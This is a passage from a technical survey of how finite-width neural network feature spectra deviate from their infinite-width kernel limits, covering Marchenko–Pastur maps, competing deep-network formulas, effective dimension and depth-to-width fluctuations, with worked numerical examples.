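Here u and v are the Gaussian values a neuron receives for the two inputs. For ReLU and the 100 orthogonal inputs of the earlier example, the numerator is 1.25 on the diagonal and 0.225 elsewhere. With 400 neurons, the diagonal entries are 0.5 with a typical error of 0.056, and the off-diagonal entries are 0.159 with a typical error of 0.024.

Errors of this size have a large effect on the eigenvalues. The kernel matrix has 99 eigenvalues equal to 0.341, but those of the 400-neuron network range from about 0.09 to 0.77. The largest belongs to a pattern of labels along which thousands of small errors happen to add up, and the smallest to one along which they cancel.

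The average eigenvalue barely changes, because it equals the average diagonal entry. The variance of the eigenvalues grows, by an amount that follows from a fact about symmetric matrices: the sum of the squared eigenvalues equals the sum of the squared entries. Noise raises the expected square of each entry by the variance of that entry, which is about m²/N for Gaussian features with variance m. Adding this up over n² entries and dividing by the n eigenvalues gives nm²/N, so

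variance of the feature spectrum = variance of the NNGP spectrum + γm²

where m is also the average eigenvalue. The increase depends on the width only through γ = n/N.

### The Marchenko–Pastur equation

Marchenko and Pastur found the whole distribution, not just its variance, in 1967. They studied the covariance matrix that one estimates from N independent samples of an n-dimensional Gaussian vector. If n and N grow with a fixed ratio γ, the spectrum of the estimate depends only on γ and the spectrum of the true covariance matrix. In the present setting the neurons are the samples, and the NNGP kernel matrix is the true covariance. The Marchenko–Pastur map takes the true spectrum to the estimated one by means of the equation

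S(z) = average over x of 1 / ( x(1 − γ − γzS(z)) − z )

- x runs over the eigenvalues of the kernel matrix or, in the limit, over their distribution.
- γ is the width ratio n/N.
- z is any complex number with a positive imaginary part.
- S(z), the Stieltjes transform, is the average of 1/(λ − z) over the unknown eigenvalues λ of the feature Gram matrix.

S determines the whole spectrum. At z = λ + iη, with η small, the imaginary part of S(z) divided by π is the density of eigenvalues near λ, blurred over a width of about η. At γ = 0 the factor in front of x is 1, so S is the transform of the NNGP spectrum.

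Since S appears on both sides, one solves the equation by iteration. For each λ on a fine grid, one puts a guess for S(z) into the right-hand side, takes the result as the next guess, and repeats until the value settles. Fan and Wang (2020), in *Spectra of the Conjugate Kernel and Neural Tangent Kernel*, extrapolated each starting guess from the two preceding grid points. They solved a larger system of equations, with one unknown per layer, and their iteration sometimes settled on a false solution with a negative imaginary part. When that happened, they restarted it from a random guess. Each curve took a few seconds to compute on a laptop.

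The equation can be solved by hand when every kernel eigenvalue is 1, γ = 1/4 and z = 1, because it reduces to S = −4/(1 + S). Repeated substitution circles the solution without approaching it, and a small η makes it converge only slowly, so it is better to average each new value with the old one. Starting from S = i, this gives −1 + 1.5i, then −0.5 + 2.08i, then −0.47 + 1.95i. The exact solution is −0.5 + 1.94i, so the density at λ = 1 is 1.94/π, or 0.62.

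For general z, the same case gives a quadratic equation, and the resulting density is positive only between (1 − √γ)² and (1 + √γ)². For γ = 1/4 these limits are 0.25 and 2.25, and multiplying them by 0.341 gives the eigenvalue range for the 400-neuron network above. If γ is greater than 1, the map also puts a share 1 − 1/γ of the eigenvalues at exactly zero. With 2000 examples and 1500 neurons this share is a quarter, because 1500 neurons can produce at most 1500 nonzero eigenvalues.

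### The theorem for a finite last layer

Features are not Gaussian, so the 1967 result does not cover them directly. El Harzli and colleagues address this in their Theorem 2, which has two parts. First, as n and d grow with a fixed ratio ψ, the spectrum of the NNGP kernel matrix converges to a fixed distribution. Second, if N also grows, with n/N fixed at γ, the spectrum of the feature Gram matrix converges to the Marchenko–Pastur map, with ratio γ, of that distribution. They assume the following:

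- The network is fully connected, without biases, and has one output.
- The hidden weights are independent Gaussian numbers and stay at their random values. Training may change only the readout.
- Every hidden layer except the last is already infinitely wide.
- The activation function is Lipschitz, meaning that its slope is bounded. ReLU and tanh both qualify.
- The inputs are independent draws from one distribution for each d, and their average squared length stays bounded as d grows.

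A network with one hidden layer meets the third condition automatically, since it has no other widths, but no deeper network that could be built in practice meets it.

In a linear network, the features in the last hidden layer are exactly Gaussian, so the 1967 result applies after a change of basis. For nonlinear networks, El Harzli and colleagues use a 2015 theorem by Banna, Merlevède and Peligrad on random matrices with correlated entries. The theorem lets them replace the features with Gaussian variables that have the same covariances, without changing the limiting spectrum.

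The prediction was tested in two simulations. The first used a linear network with N = 300, n = 200 and Gaussian inputs of dimension d = 400, so that γ = 2/3 and ψ = 1/2. The limiting NNGP spectrum is known exactly here and lies between 0.09 and 2.91. Solving the Marchenko–Pastur equation for the edges gives a much wider range for the feature spectrum, from 0.01 to 4.81. The histogram of simulated eigenvalues closely followed the predicted curve.

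The second simulation used a ReLU network with N = 600 on n = 300 MNIST images of the digits 0 and 1, with 784 pixels each. El Harzli and colleagues estimated the kernel matrix from a much wider random network, although the arc-cosine formula would have given it exactly. They again found excellent agreement. Because this simulation compares a narrow random network with a wide one, it tests the map but not the kernel formula.

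For one hidden layer, the result was already known. Louart, Liao and Couillet (2017), in *A Random Matrix Approach to Neural Networks*, considered a single random layer with a Lipschitz activation, and a fixed data matrix whose largest singular value stays bounded as the matrix grows. In the notation used here, they proved that the transform of the feature spectrum approaches

S(z) = average over x of 1 / ( x/(1 + δ) − z )

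where x again runs over the eigenvalues of the NNGP matrix, and δ solves an equation of its own. Working through that equation gives 1/(1 + δ) = 1 − γ − γzS(z), so the two formulas are the same. El Harzli and colleagues describe the earlier formula as depending on the whole NNGP matrix and not only on its spectrum, but an average over eigenvalues depends on nothing else.

The earlier theorem, by Louart and colleagues, is stronger in one respect, because it approximates the resolvent (the inverse matrix from which one computes S) and not only its average. The approximation therefore also gives information about eigenvectors. Louart and colleagues suggest that the eigenvectors of isolated eigenvalues behave as they would for Gaussian features with the same covariance.

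They also show that the kernel has to match the network's weight distribution. They used the activation 1 − t²/2 on two classes of Gaussian data that differ only in covariance. With Gaussian weights, the kernel matrix had an isolated eigenvalue whose eigenvector separated the classes. With weights of 1 or −1, which have the same mean and variance as the Gaussian weights, there was no isolated eigenvalue, and the network could not classify the data at any width. The two weight distributions give different kernels, although the map from kernel spectrum to feature spectrum is the same.

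### Testing the assumptions on the data

El Harzli and colleagues present their result as stronger than Fan and Wang's because it needs only mild assumptions, chiefly that the average length of the inputs is bounded. That bound is too weak to prove either part of the theorem.

The first part can fail because the data distribution may change with d. Suppose the inputs vary equally in all directions when d is even, but only in half of the directions when d is odd. Their average length can be the same in both cases, yet the spectrum alternates between two shapes and never converges. The published argument relies on kernel eigenvalues converging to Mercer eigenvalues, which holds for a fixed distribution in a fixed dimension. It is safer to state the convergence of the NNGP spectrum as an assumption.

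The Marchenko–Pastur map fails for inputs that have a large component in common. Suppose the first coordinate of every input is 100 and the other 600 coordinates form a random Gaussian vector of length about one. A ReLU neuron then receives 100w + g, where w is its weight on the first coordinate and g is a standard Gaussian number that differs between inputs. Almost half of the neurons have w below about −0.03, and such a neuron usually outputs zero on all 300 inputs in a sample. A network with N = 400 therefore has only about 205 working features for 300 examples, so about 95 of the 300 kernel eigenvalues are exactly zero, whereas the map with γ = 0.75 predicts no zero eigenvalues.

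Replacing the features with Gaussian numbers causes the problem, because a row of Gaussian numbers with the right covariances is never zero on every input. The replacement therefore turns 205 active neurons and 195 inactive ones into 400 active ones.

Centring the inputs solves this for a network with one hidden layer, but in deeper networks the non-zero mean of ReLU features creates a new common component. For nearly orthogonal inputs, this component accounts for about 32% of the variance of a second-layer neuron's input, so some neurons are active on most inputs and others are inactive on most. For two hidden ReLU layers, the first infinitely wide, the same entry-by-entry variance calculation shows that the second layer's finite width adds about 1.38 times as much variance to the bulk as the map predicts.

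Louart and colleagues require bounded singular values, which excludes data of this kind. Their theorem also yields a sound version of Theorem 2 for deep networks. If all earlier layers are infinitely wide and the kernel matrix of the next-to-last layer has a bounded largest eigenvalue, one can treat that matrix as the Gram matrix of the data. The eigenvalue stays bounded for tanh and nearly orthogonal inputs, but for ReLU the eigenvalue of the constant pattern grows in proportion to n.

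**Data of low dimension.** For some data the theorem holds but is uninformative. Take 1000 points evenly spaced on a circle of radius one, in a plane within a space of any dimension, and a single ReLU layer. The eigenvalues of the kernel matrix are 1000 times the Fourier coefficients of the arc-cosine kernel:

| Frequency | Eigenvalue | Number of eigenvectors |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 203 | 1 |
| 1 | 125 | 2 |
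| 2 | 22.5 | 2 |
| 4 | 0.90 | 2 |
| 6 | 0.17 | 2 |
| 8 | 0.05 | 2 |
| 10 | 0.02 | 2 |

The other 987 eigenvalues are all below 0.01. As the number of points n increases, the listed eigenvalues grow in proportion to n, but the share of eigenvalues above any fixed level tends to zero, so the limiting distribution puts all its weight at zero. If every x in the Marchenko–Pastur equation is zero, the solution is S(z) = −1/z for every γ. The theorem therefore gives the same limiting spectrum whether the network has ten times as many neurons as examples or a tenth as many.

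The readout depends almost entirely on the 13 eigenvalues in the table, which the limit does not describe. Estimating them amounts to estimating a 13 × 13 covariance matrix from N neurons, so their relative errors shrink as 1/√N regardless of the number of examples. γ is therefore the wrong measure of how well the spectra match for such data.

*Discrete signaling mediates chaotic regularization in recurrent neural networks* (2026) points out that a finite kernel matrix approximates each eigenvalue of the kernel once for every eigenfunction that shares it. On a circle, at most two eigenfunctions share an eigenvalue, but in 1000 dimensions the groups are much larger, with 1000 linear functions and about 500,000 quadratic ones. With high-dimensional data, the bulk consists of the approximate eigenvalues from these large groups, each group spread out by noise.

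Real data often combine both types, with a few strong directions and many weak ones. The theorem then describes the weak ones at best.

### Finite width in every layer

Fan and Wang had already treated networks in which every layer has finite width. They work in the proportional regime, with a separate ratio γₗ = n/Nₗ for each layer ℓ. They normalise the activation function φ so that its output has mean zero and variance one for a standard Gaussian input. The result depends on φ only through b, its average slope over such inputs, and b² is at most 1. If μₗ is the limiting spectrum of the Gram matrix at layer ℓ, and μ₀ that of the inputs, their theorem is the recursion

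μₗ = Marchenko–Pastur map, with ratio γₗ, of (1 − b²) + b²μₗ₋₁

The expression (1 − b²) + b²μ means that every eigenvalue λ in μ becomes 1 − b² + b²λ.

Each layer changes the spectrum in two ways. First, the nonlinearity rescales it. By El Karoui's approximation, the expected Gram matrix is b² times the previous one plus (1 − b²) times the identity, with no constant term because the activation has mean zero. Second, the layer's finite number of neurons adds noise, which the Marchenko–Pastur map describes.

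For this to work, the inputs have to be almost orthogonal. Fan and Wang require that

- every squared length is within ε of 1, and every inner product between two different inputs is at most ε in size
- ε shrinks faster than n^(−1/4)
- the largest singular value of the data matrix stays bounded, as does the sum of the squared deviations of the squared lengths from 1
- the spectrum of the input Gram matrix converges.

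Independent high-dimensional inputs with mean zero are usually close enough to orthogonal, even if their coordinates are correlated, because their inner products are of size √(log n / d). Inputs on a circle or with a large common component are not. The activation must also have bounded first and second derivatives, which excludes ReLU. The proof shows, layer by layer, that almost orthogonal inputs produce almost orthogonal outputs.

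Chouard (2023), in *Deterministic equivalent of the Conjugate Kernel matrix associated to Artificial Neural Networks*, proves the same recursion by a different method that tracks the size of the errors. For independent inputs, the error in S(z) shrinks about as fast as (log n)/√n. Like Fan and Wang, Chouard requires almost orthogonal inputs and an activation with mean zero. The activation otherwise only needs to be Lipschitz, so ReLU minus its mean qualifies, and the network can have random biases. *Deterministic equivalent and error universality of deep random features learning* (2023) also requires the activation to have mean zero, which keeps a common component from forming inside the network.

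Fan and Wang compared the recursion's predictions with simulated networks at initialisation, when the weights are random. The first network had five hidden layers of 6000 neurons, a rescaled arctan activation, and n = 3000 Gaussian inputs of dimension 1000. The second network had five layers of 10,000 neurons and used 5000 CIFAR-10 images of dimension 3072. Fan and Wang first removed the ten leading principal components from the images, because photographs have a few strong directions of variation that give many pairs of images large inner products. In both cases γ was 1/2 in every layer, and the eigenvalues of the last layer's Gram matrix closely followed the predicted curve.

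When the CIFAR-10 test was repeated without removing the principal components, the prediction for the Gram matrix was still accurate, so the orthogonality condition may be stricter than necessary for the bulk of this spectrum.

They also predicted the spectrum of the NTK, which in the limit matches the spectrum of a weighted sum of all the layers' Gram matrices plus a multiple of the identity. The identity term keeps the NTK's eigenvalues away from zero at initialisation, even where the feature Gram matrix has many near zero. The prediction was accurate for the Gaussian inputs and the reduced images, but not for the original images, even though the theory held for the features on those images.

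### Two formulas for deep networks

In *Bayesian Treatment of the Spectrum of the Empirical Kernel*, El Harzli and Cuenca Grau (2025) give a different formula for networks whose layers all have finite width. They start from the NNGP spectrum of the full network and apply one Marchenko–Pastur map per layer, with no rescaling in between. They derive this from Theorem 2 "by immediate induction". In a footnote, they credit Fan and Wang with the first version of the result and describe the 2024 theorem as extending it to a more general setting. However, the two formulas give different spectra.

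The variance rule from the start of this section is enough to show it. With Fan and Wang's normalisation the average eigenvalue is always 1, so each Marchenko–Pastur map adds γ to the variance, and each rescaling multiplies the variance by b⁴. If all layers have the same ratio γ, Fan and Wang's recursion gives

v(L) = γ + b⁴ v(L−1)

for the variance after L layers. Noise that enters at one layer shrinks by a factor of b⁴ at every later one, so finite width contributes γ(1 + b⁴ + b⁸ + …) in total, with L terms. In the other formula all the maps come after the last nonlinearity, nothing shrinks the noise, and the total is Lγ. The two totals agree for a single layer. For two or more they agree only if b² = 1, which requires a linear activation.

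The induction fails at its second step. Theorem 2 describes the last layer when all earlier layers are infinitely wide. If the layer before it is also finite, the expected Gram matrix of the last layer is no longer the NNGP matrix. It is instead the result of applying the nonlinearity to the previous layer's noisy Gram matrix, which shrinks both the noise and the signal. Fan and Wang's formula has a proof under stated conditions, and Chouard has given a second proof. El Harzli and Cuenca Grau support their formula only with the remark about induction, and their nonlinear experiments used a single hidden layer, where the formulas agree.

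For Fan and Wang's Gaussian test network, b² is about 0.956, and the competing predictions for the variance of the eigenvalues are as follows:

| Spectrum | Variance |
|---|---|
| Gram matrix of the inputs | 3.0 |
| NNGP kernel matrix after five layers | 1.9 |
| Only the last layer finite (Theorem 2) | 2.4 |
| All layers finite, Fan and Wang | 4.0 |
| All layers finite, El Harzli and Cuenca Grau | 4.4 |

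The largest gap is between the NNGP spectrum and the real network's spectrum. Theorem 2 accounts for only about a quarter of this gap because most of the noise comes from the four earlier layers. The last two predictions are close because arctan is nearly linear on these inputs, so they would be hard to tell apart in a histogram.

An activation with b = 0 would clearly separate the proved formula from the composition of two maps. One example is the absolute value, shifted and scaled to mean zero and variance one. It is Lipschitz, so Chouard's theorem covers it. With two hidden layers and γ = 1/2, the noise from the first layer does not affect the bulk of the second. The proved formula gives a variance of 0.5 and a bulk that ends at 2.91, whereas composing two maps gives a variance of 1 and a bulk that ends at 4.41.

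The difference also grows with depth. For ReLU with its mean subtracted, b⁴ is about 0.54, so the contribution of finite width levels off at about 2.2γ as depth increases, while the unproved formula gives 10γ at ten layers.

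## How wide a network must be for the spectra to match

Widening a network reduces γ = n/N, which reduces the distortion of the spectrum. If most of the kernel's eigenvalues are similar in size, a close match takes hundreds of neurons per example. If a few eigenvalues dominate, a few hundred neurons in total can be enough, however many examples there are.

### The equation as γ goes to zero

The width affects the Marchenko–Pastur equation only through the factor 1 − γ − γzS(z). This factor is 1 at γ = 0, where, as El Harzli and colleagues note, the equation gives the NNGP spectrum. Since |S(z)| is at most 1/η, where η is the imaginary part of z, the factor differs from 1 by at most γ(1 + |z|/η). If we view the spectrum with a fixed blur η, the error therefore shrinks in proportion to γ. Fine detail converges more slowly. When all kernel eigenvalues equal x, |S(z)| grows to about 1/(x√γ) near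 x, so the factor differs from 1 by about √γ. The single eigenvalue becomes a band that extends about 2x√γ to either side, so making the network 100 times wider narrows the band only tenfold.

### Three different limits

The claim that a network's features converge to the NNGP "as the width goes to infinity" can refer to three limits.

If the set of n examples stays fixed while the width N grows, every entry and every eigenvalue of the feature Gram matrix converges. The eigenvectors also converge, unless the kernel matrix has repeated eigenvalues. Neal's limit and the bounds of Agazzi and colleagues both assume a fixed set of examples, and the constants in those bounds depend on the set of inputs.

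In the theorem of El Harzli and colleagues, n and N grow together, and γ goes to zero only after that limit is taken. At any fixed γ, the distortion persists however large n and N are. For example, a network with 10,000 neurons and 10,000 orthogonal inputs has almost the same eigenvalue histogram as one with 100 of each. Fan and Wang show with a linear activation function how this differs from keeping n fixed. The Gram matrix converges to that of the inputs when n is fixed, but its spectrum keeps an extra noise component under proportional growth.

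Wang and Zhu (2021), in *Deformed semicircle law and concentration of nonlinear random matrices*, call the case where the width N grows faster than n the ultra-wide regime, and point out that it differs from the sequential limit. A theorem about proportional growth holds for each fixed γ once n is large enough, but how large n must be may depend on γ. The theorem therefore does not cover a sequence of networks with N = n^1.5, where γ changes at every step.

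The spectra can converge slowly even when N grows faster than n. If N = n log n, a million examples call for about 14 million neurons. γ is then 0.07, and a band of equal kernel eigenvalues still spreads from about half to 1.6 times its proper value.

Wang and Zhu study networks with one hidden layer, nearly orthogonal inputs and an activation function with mean zero and variance one. They subtract the NNGP matrix from the feature Gram matrix and multiply the difference by √(N/n), where N is the number of neurons and n the number of examples, so that it does not vanish as N/n grows. The eigenvalues of the result follow a deformed semicircle law. If the activation function has average slope b = 0, their histogram is an exact semicircle from −2 to 2, whatever the data. Otherwise, the histogram's shape depends on the spectrum of the data. The prediction closely matched simulations with 1000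 to 2000 examples and about 100 neurons per example.

Each eigenvalue of the Gram matrix differs from its NNGP counterpart by at most the largest absolute eigenvalue of the difference matrix. For data with bounded singular values, Wang and Zhu show that this maximum is at most a constant times (√γ + γ), with probability at least 1 − 4e^(−2n). The bound covers all eigenvalues at once, including outliers, and only its constant can be improved.

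### One hundred inputs again

For 100 orthogonal inputs and one ReLU layer, the NNGP matrix has 99 eigenvalues at 0.341 and one at 16.26. In a finite network the 99 equal eigenvalues spread over a band from 0.341(1 − √γ)² to 0.341(1 + √γ)². The largest eigenvalue is approximately an average over neurons, so we can compute its typical error directly:

| Neurons | γ | Band of 99 eigenvalues | Largest eigenvalue |
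|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 | 0 to 1.36 | 16.6 ± 0.5 |
| 1,000 | 0.1 | 0.16 to 0.59 | 16.29 ± 0.15 |
| 10,000 | 0.01 | 0.28 to 0.41 | 16.26 ± 0.05 |
| 100,000 | 0.001 | 0.32 to 0.36 | 16.26 ± 0.015 |
| Infinite | 0 | 0.341 | 16.26 |

With ten neurons per example, a readout on the network's features fits some patterns in the band 3.7 times as fast as others, although the kernel predicts the same speed for all of them. With 100 neurons per example, the ratio is still 1.5. The network needs about 4/δ² neurons per example to keep the relative error at the edges of the band to at most δ, which is 400 for 10% and 40,000 for 1%.

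The largest eigenvalue is already within a few percent at 100 neurons. Its eigenvector averages over all the inputs, so every neuron contributes nearly the same amount. Other isolated eigenvalues converge more slowly. If the features along an eigenvector are roughly Gaussian, the typical relative error with N neurons is √(2/N), or 14% at 100 neurons and 4.5% at 1000. The table's absolute errors for the largest eigenvalue and for the band are similar. The largest eigenvalue has a small relative error only because the eigenvalue itself is large, at 16.26.

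### The largest eigenvalues

Fan and Wang caution that convergence of the histogram does not guarantee a match for the largest and smallest eigenvalues. An outlier in the kernel's spectrum can be missing from the network's. Suppose most kernel eigenvalues equal x and one has a larger value, ℓ. In the standard theory of "spiked" covariance matrices with Gaussian features, the outlier remains visible only if ℓ is greater than x(1 + √γ), where γ is the number of examples divided by the number of neurons. It then appears at ℓ + γxℓ/(ℓ − x), which is higher than its kernel value. With 100 examples, x = 0.341 and ℓ = 0.6, the network needs at least 173 neurons. In a narrower network, the outlier can't be distinguished from the other eigenvalues, and the network's top eigenvector is almost unrelated to the kernel's.

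Real features are not Gaussian, and this matters more for outliers than for the bulk. *Largest Eigenvalues of the Conjugate Kernel of Single-Layered Neural Networks* (2022) shows that whether outliers appear, and where, depends on the distributions of the weights and the data and on the ratios between the dimensions. In its simulations, one choice of ratios gave no outliers and another gave two. *Eigen-Spike Emergence and Quadratic Equivalents for Conjugate Kernels on Nonlinearly Separable Data* (2026) shows that, for a simplified version of the Gram matrix, outliers lie exactly where the determinant of a certain 3 × 3 matrix is zero.

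### The smallest eigenvalue

The smallest eigenvalue is zero until there are at least as many neurons as examples, then rises slowly. In the 100-input case, it is still about 0.16 at 1000 neurons, less than half the kernel's value.

Wang and Zhu prove a lower bound by expanding the activation function in Hermite polynomials. These are uncorrelated for Gaussian inputs, so the squared coefficients add up to the variance of the activation function. In the ultra-wide limit, the smallest eigenvalue is at least the variance left after removing degrees 1, 2 and 3. For ReLU with its mean subtracted, the variance is 0.341 and those degrees account for 0.330 of it, so the bound is 0.011. This is loose, since the true value is 0.341 for orthogonal inputs, and El Karoui's approximation gives 0.091 for random inputs when n is larger than d but of similar size.

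The theorem holds for widths as small as a constant multiple of n, whereas an earlier result cited by Wang and Zhu needed an extra factor of log² n. The theorem excludes linear activation functions, for which the smallest eigenvalue depends entirely on the data and can be zero.

The NTK needs far less width. Wang and Zhu prove that, under similar conditions, its smallest eigenvalue stays away from zero as long as the width N grows faster than log n. The hidden weights provide roughly d gradients per neuron, so the NTK can have full rank with far fewer neurons than examples.

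### Eigenvectors

The eigenvector of a well-separated eigenvalue converges quickly as the network widens. In the 100-input example, the spiked theory gives a squared overlap between the network's top eigenvector and the constant pattern of 0.98 at 100 neurons and 0.998 at 1000.

The NNGP matrix gives 99 patterns in the bulk the same eigenvalue, so it does not determine a unique set of eigenvectors for them. A finite network splits these eigenvalues slightly, which gives 99 particular eigenvectors that depend on its random weights. Making the network wider brings the eigenvalues closer together, but two networks with different random weights still have unrelated eigenvectors in the bulk.

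Even if the kernel's eigenvalues are all distinct, its eigenvectors are sensitive to errors in the Gram matrix. With N neurons, these errors mix two eigenvectors by about 1/√N divided by the gap between their eigenvalues. For n examples, neighbouring eigenvalues in a bulk of fixed width are about 1/n apart, so individual eigenvectors become reliable only when N is much larger than n², or many millions of neurons for 2000 examples. The mixing does limited harm because it mostly involves patterns with nearly equal eigenvalues, which the readout fits at nearly the same speed.

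### Effective dimension

Orthogonal inputs are a hard case because nearly all of the kernel matrix's eigenvalues are the same size. Many other kernel matrices have a few large eigenvalues and many tiny ones.

The effective dimension D is the sum of λ/(λ + σ²) over all eigenvalues λ, where σ² is the readout's assumed noise variance, also called the ridge. An eigenvalue far above the ridge adds almost 1 to the sum and one far below adds almost nothing, so D is a soft count of the eigenvalues above the ridge.

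With σ² = 0.5, D is about 7 for the 1000 points on a circle from the previous section and about 11 for 10,000 points. For orthogonal inputs, D is 41 with 100 examples and about 400 with 1000, so it grows nearly in proportion to n.

*Random Fourier Features for Kernel Ridge Regression* (2018) adds the ridge to both the approximate and the exact kernel matrix, and requires the two sums to agree to within a small relative error in every direction. In directions where the kernel's eigenvalues are much smaller than the ridge, the ridge dominates both sums, so errors in those eigenvalues have little effect on the match.

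*On the Benefits of Rank in Attention Layers* (2024) credits Bach with a standard argument that on the order of D log D random features are enough to match the accuracy of ridge regression with the full kernel. For the 1000 points on the circle, D log D is about 14. Even with a generous constant, this is far below the thousands of neurons that a rule based on γ would require.

D alone does not always determine the required width, because a network's features are sampled independently of the data. If the most important features come from rare weight values, the network must be wider to include them. *Generalization Properties of Learning with Random Features* (2016) shows that far fewer features than examples are enough in many cases. In one case, however, its bound is of order n even though the effective dimension is small, and the proof suggests that sampling features independently of the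 data may be the reason.

*Random feature approximation for general spectral methods* (Nguyen and Mücke, 2025) reviews how many random features are required for an error of order 1/√n with n training examples. The requirement fell from order n (Rahimi and Recht, 2007) to √n log n (Rudi and Rosasco, 2016) and then to √n (Lanthaler and Nelsen, 2023). The paper extends the √n log n result from ridge regression to gradient descent and its accelerated versions. In an experiment with 5000 examples of particle-physics data of dimension d = 14, the test error stopped improving beyond a number of features of order d√n, or about 1000.

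In these theorems, the √n neurons have to reproduce only the eigenvalues that exceed the ridge, not the whole spectrum. The theorems divide the kernel matrix by n and use a ridge of about 1/√n, which corresponds to a ridge of √n on the undivided matrix. For 10,000 examples, that ridge is 100. If the diagonal entries of the undivided matrix are 0.5, its eigenvalues add up to 5000, so at most 50 of them can exceed the ridge. Defilippis, Loureiro and Misiakiewicz (2024), in *Dimension-free deterministic equivalents and scaling laws for random feature regression*, give a tight result for the smallest number of features that reaches the best possible error rate when the eigenvalues follow a power law.

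The savings depend heavily on the dimension of the data. For inputs spread evenly over a sphere in d dimensions, the ReLU eigenvalue at degree ℓ is of order n/ℓ^(d+2), so it exceeds a fixed ridge up to a degree of about n^(1/(d+2)). There are about ℓ^(d−1) eigenfunctions up to degree ℓ, so the effective dimension grows as n^((d−1)/(d+2)). This is n^0.25 on a circle, n^0.4 on an ordinary sphere, n^0.75 in ten dimensions and n^0.97 in a hundred. In high dimension, the width therefore has to grow almost as fast as n unless the data vary in only a few directions.

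Other kernels behave similarly. *Fast Statistical Leverage Score Approximation in Kernel Ridge Regression* (2021) notes that most common kernels have nearly singular matrices. For the Matérn kernel, a standard choice in spatial statistics, it gives an effective dimension of order n^(d/(2ν+2d)) at the best ridge, where n is the number of examples, d is the input dimension and ν measures smoothness. With d = 3 and ν = 3/2, that is about 100 for a million examples.

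Finite width can also affect how the spectrum decays. According to *Power-Law Spectrum of the Random Feature Model* (2026), when there are more features than input dimensions, the nonlinearity may extend the power law in the data's spectrum across all the features.

### Depth divided by width

A deep network can miss its Gaussian limit even with a single example, where γ is tiny. In a ReLU network without biases, hidden weights with variance 2/N keep the squared length of the features constant on average. Each layer multiplies this squared length by an average over N neurons, which has mean 1 and variance 5/N. In the infinite-width limit, this factor is exactly 1. At finite width, the fluctuations compound across layers, so after L layers the logarithm of the squared length has a variance of about 5L/N.

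In *The Neural Covariance SDE*, Li, Nica and Roy (2022) derive the limit in which depth L and width N grow together. The squared length of a feature vector, which is a diagonal entry of the feature Gram matrix up to scaling, becomes log-Gaussian, and its logarithm has mean −2.5L/N and variance 5L/N. For ten layers of 100 neurons, the median squared length is 22% below the kernel's value, and networks typically differ from that median by a factor of two in either direction. For ten layers of 1000 neurons, the typical deviation is about 22%.

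In deep ReLU networks, different inputs have nearly parallel features, so they share most of these fluctuations. The whole spectrum then scales up or down, which changes all learning speeds by the same factor.

The correlations between inputs also drift. Li and colleagues simulated 8192 networks, each with 150 layers of 150 neurons, on two inputs with an initial correlation of 0.3. The correlation approached 1 faster than the kernel formula predicts. Its random fluctuations become very small near 1, so inputs that become highly correlated by chance tend to stay that way. The NNGP kernel therefore overestimates the small eigenvalues of such a network, which measure how well its features distinguish inputs. Making the activation function more nearly linear as the network grows prevents the correlation from collapsing to 1, but the Gram matrix remains random.

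Hanin and Nica (2019), in *Finite Depth and Width Corrections to the Neural Tangent Kernel*, had found the same exponent for the NTK. The ratio of the mean square of its diagonal entries to their squared mean grows like e^(5L/N). When the layers have different widths, the sum of 1/width over the layers replaces L/N, so one narrow layer can increase this ratio more than all the other layers together. For example, ten layers of 1000 neurons contribute 0.01 to the sum, while one layer of 20 neurons contributes 0.05.

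*Neural Tangent Kernel Beyond the Infinite-Width Limit* (Seleznova and Kutyniok, 2022) shows that the NTK's relative fluctuations depend on the variance of the initial weights. They grow exponentially with the depth-to-width ratio L/N if the variance is 2/N or more, and vanish in the limit if it is smaller. Smaller weights do not reduce the relative fluctuations of the feature spectrum, because rescaling the weights of a ReLU network whose biases start at zero multiplies all its features by a constant. The NTK becomes predictable only because the gradients of the last few layers' biases come to dominate it.

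Residual networks, which add each layer's input to its output, fluctuate less. Li, Nica and Roy (2021), in *The Future is Log-Gaussian*, weight the input and output equally. They find that the coefficient 5 falls to 2.25 in a variant where each neuron randomly uses either ReLU or its mirror image. Ordinary residual networks fluctuate more than this variant because their layers are correlated. The formula for them depends on an unproved conjecture that simulations support. At width 100 and depth 10, their outputs already departed clearly from the Gaussian prediction.

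### Bounds for a given width and sample

The results above are mostly limits or orders of magnitude, but recent work also bounds the distance between a network of given width and its Gaussian process on a given set of inputs. The usual measure is the quadratic Wasserstein distance, which is the root-mean-square gap between samples from the two distributions when they are paired to make that gap as small as possible.

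*Lifting Finite-Sample Gaussian Approximation of Wide Neural Networks to Functional Convergence* (Wiederhold, Ayday and Ghoshdastidar, 2026) starts from Basteri and Trevisan's error bound of the form C/√N, where N is the number of neurons in a hidden layer. For one hidden layer, C is the typical size of a single neuron's error over the whole kernel matrix, divided by the square root of the smallest positive kernel eigenvalue. For 100 orthogonal inputs and ReLU, C is about 83. The vector of 100 outputs has a typical length of 7.1, so the bound is useful only above roughly 140 neurons, where it drops below that length. It guarantees an error of at most 10% of that length at about 14,000 neurons.

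The small eigenvalue in the denominator makes the bound very loose for smooth kernels. For 1000 points on a circle, the smallest positive eigenvalue is below 10⁻⁸ and C is about eight million, even though the effective dimension is only 7. Wiederhold and colleagues avoid this by assuming that the smallest positive eigenvalue grows in proportion to n. The distance is then at most a constant times √(n/N), so the width must again grow faster than the number of examples. They verify the assumption for polynomial activation functions on regular grids of inputs, but it fails for any kernel whose rank keeps growing with n.

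Dividing the error across n inputs by √n gives an error per input of order 1/√N, where N is the network's width, whatever the number of inputs. Wiederhold and colleagues use this to compare the network and the Gaussian process as whole functions. For one hidden layer and a polynomial activation function, the largest gap over any bounded region also shrinks as 1/√N. The known bounds for ReLU shrink much more slowly. For inputs on an ordinary sphere, the bound they list shrinks slightly more slowly than N^(−1/22), so halving it would take a network more than four million times as wide. Nobody knows whether the true error is close to this bound.

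These distances have another drawback for the spectral proxy because they compare distributions over random networks, where one network's errors can cancel another's. When the kernel matrix is invertible and the inputs are fixed, the distance shrinks as 1/N, but the Gram matrix of any single network still has errors of order 1/√N. A large collection of random networks can therefore be nearly indistinguishable from the Gaussian process even though each network's spectrum is visibly different from that of the Gaussian process.

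## What the matched spectrum predicts about test error

When training changes only the readout, the feature Gram matrix stays fixed, and the network's predictions follow from it by matrix algebra. The test error then depends on the inverses of the matrix's eigenvalues, so the small ones can have a large effect on it. These are also the eigenvalues that require the most width to match the kernel's.

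### Inverse eigenvalues in the test error

Let K be the feature Gram matrix of the n training inputs and y the vector of their labels. For a new input x, let k(x) be the vector of inner products between its features and those of the training inputs, divided by N. With ridge σ², the trained readout predicts

f(x) = k(x)ᵀ (K + σ²I)⁻¹ y

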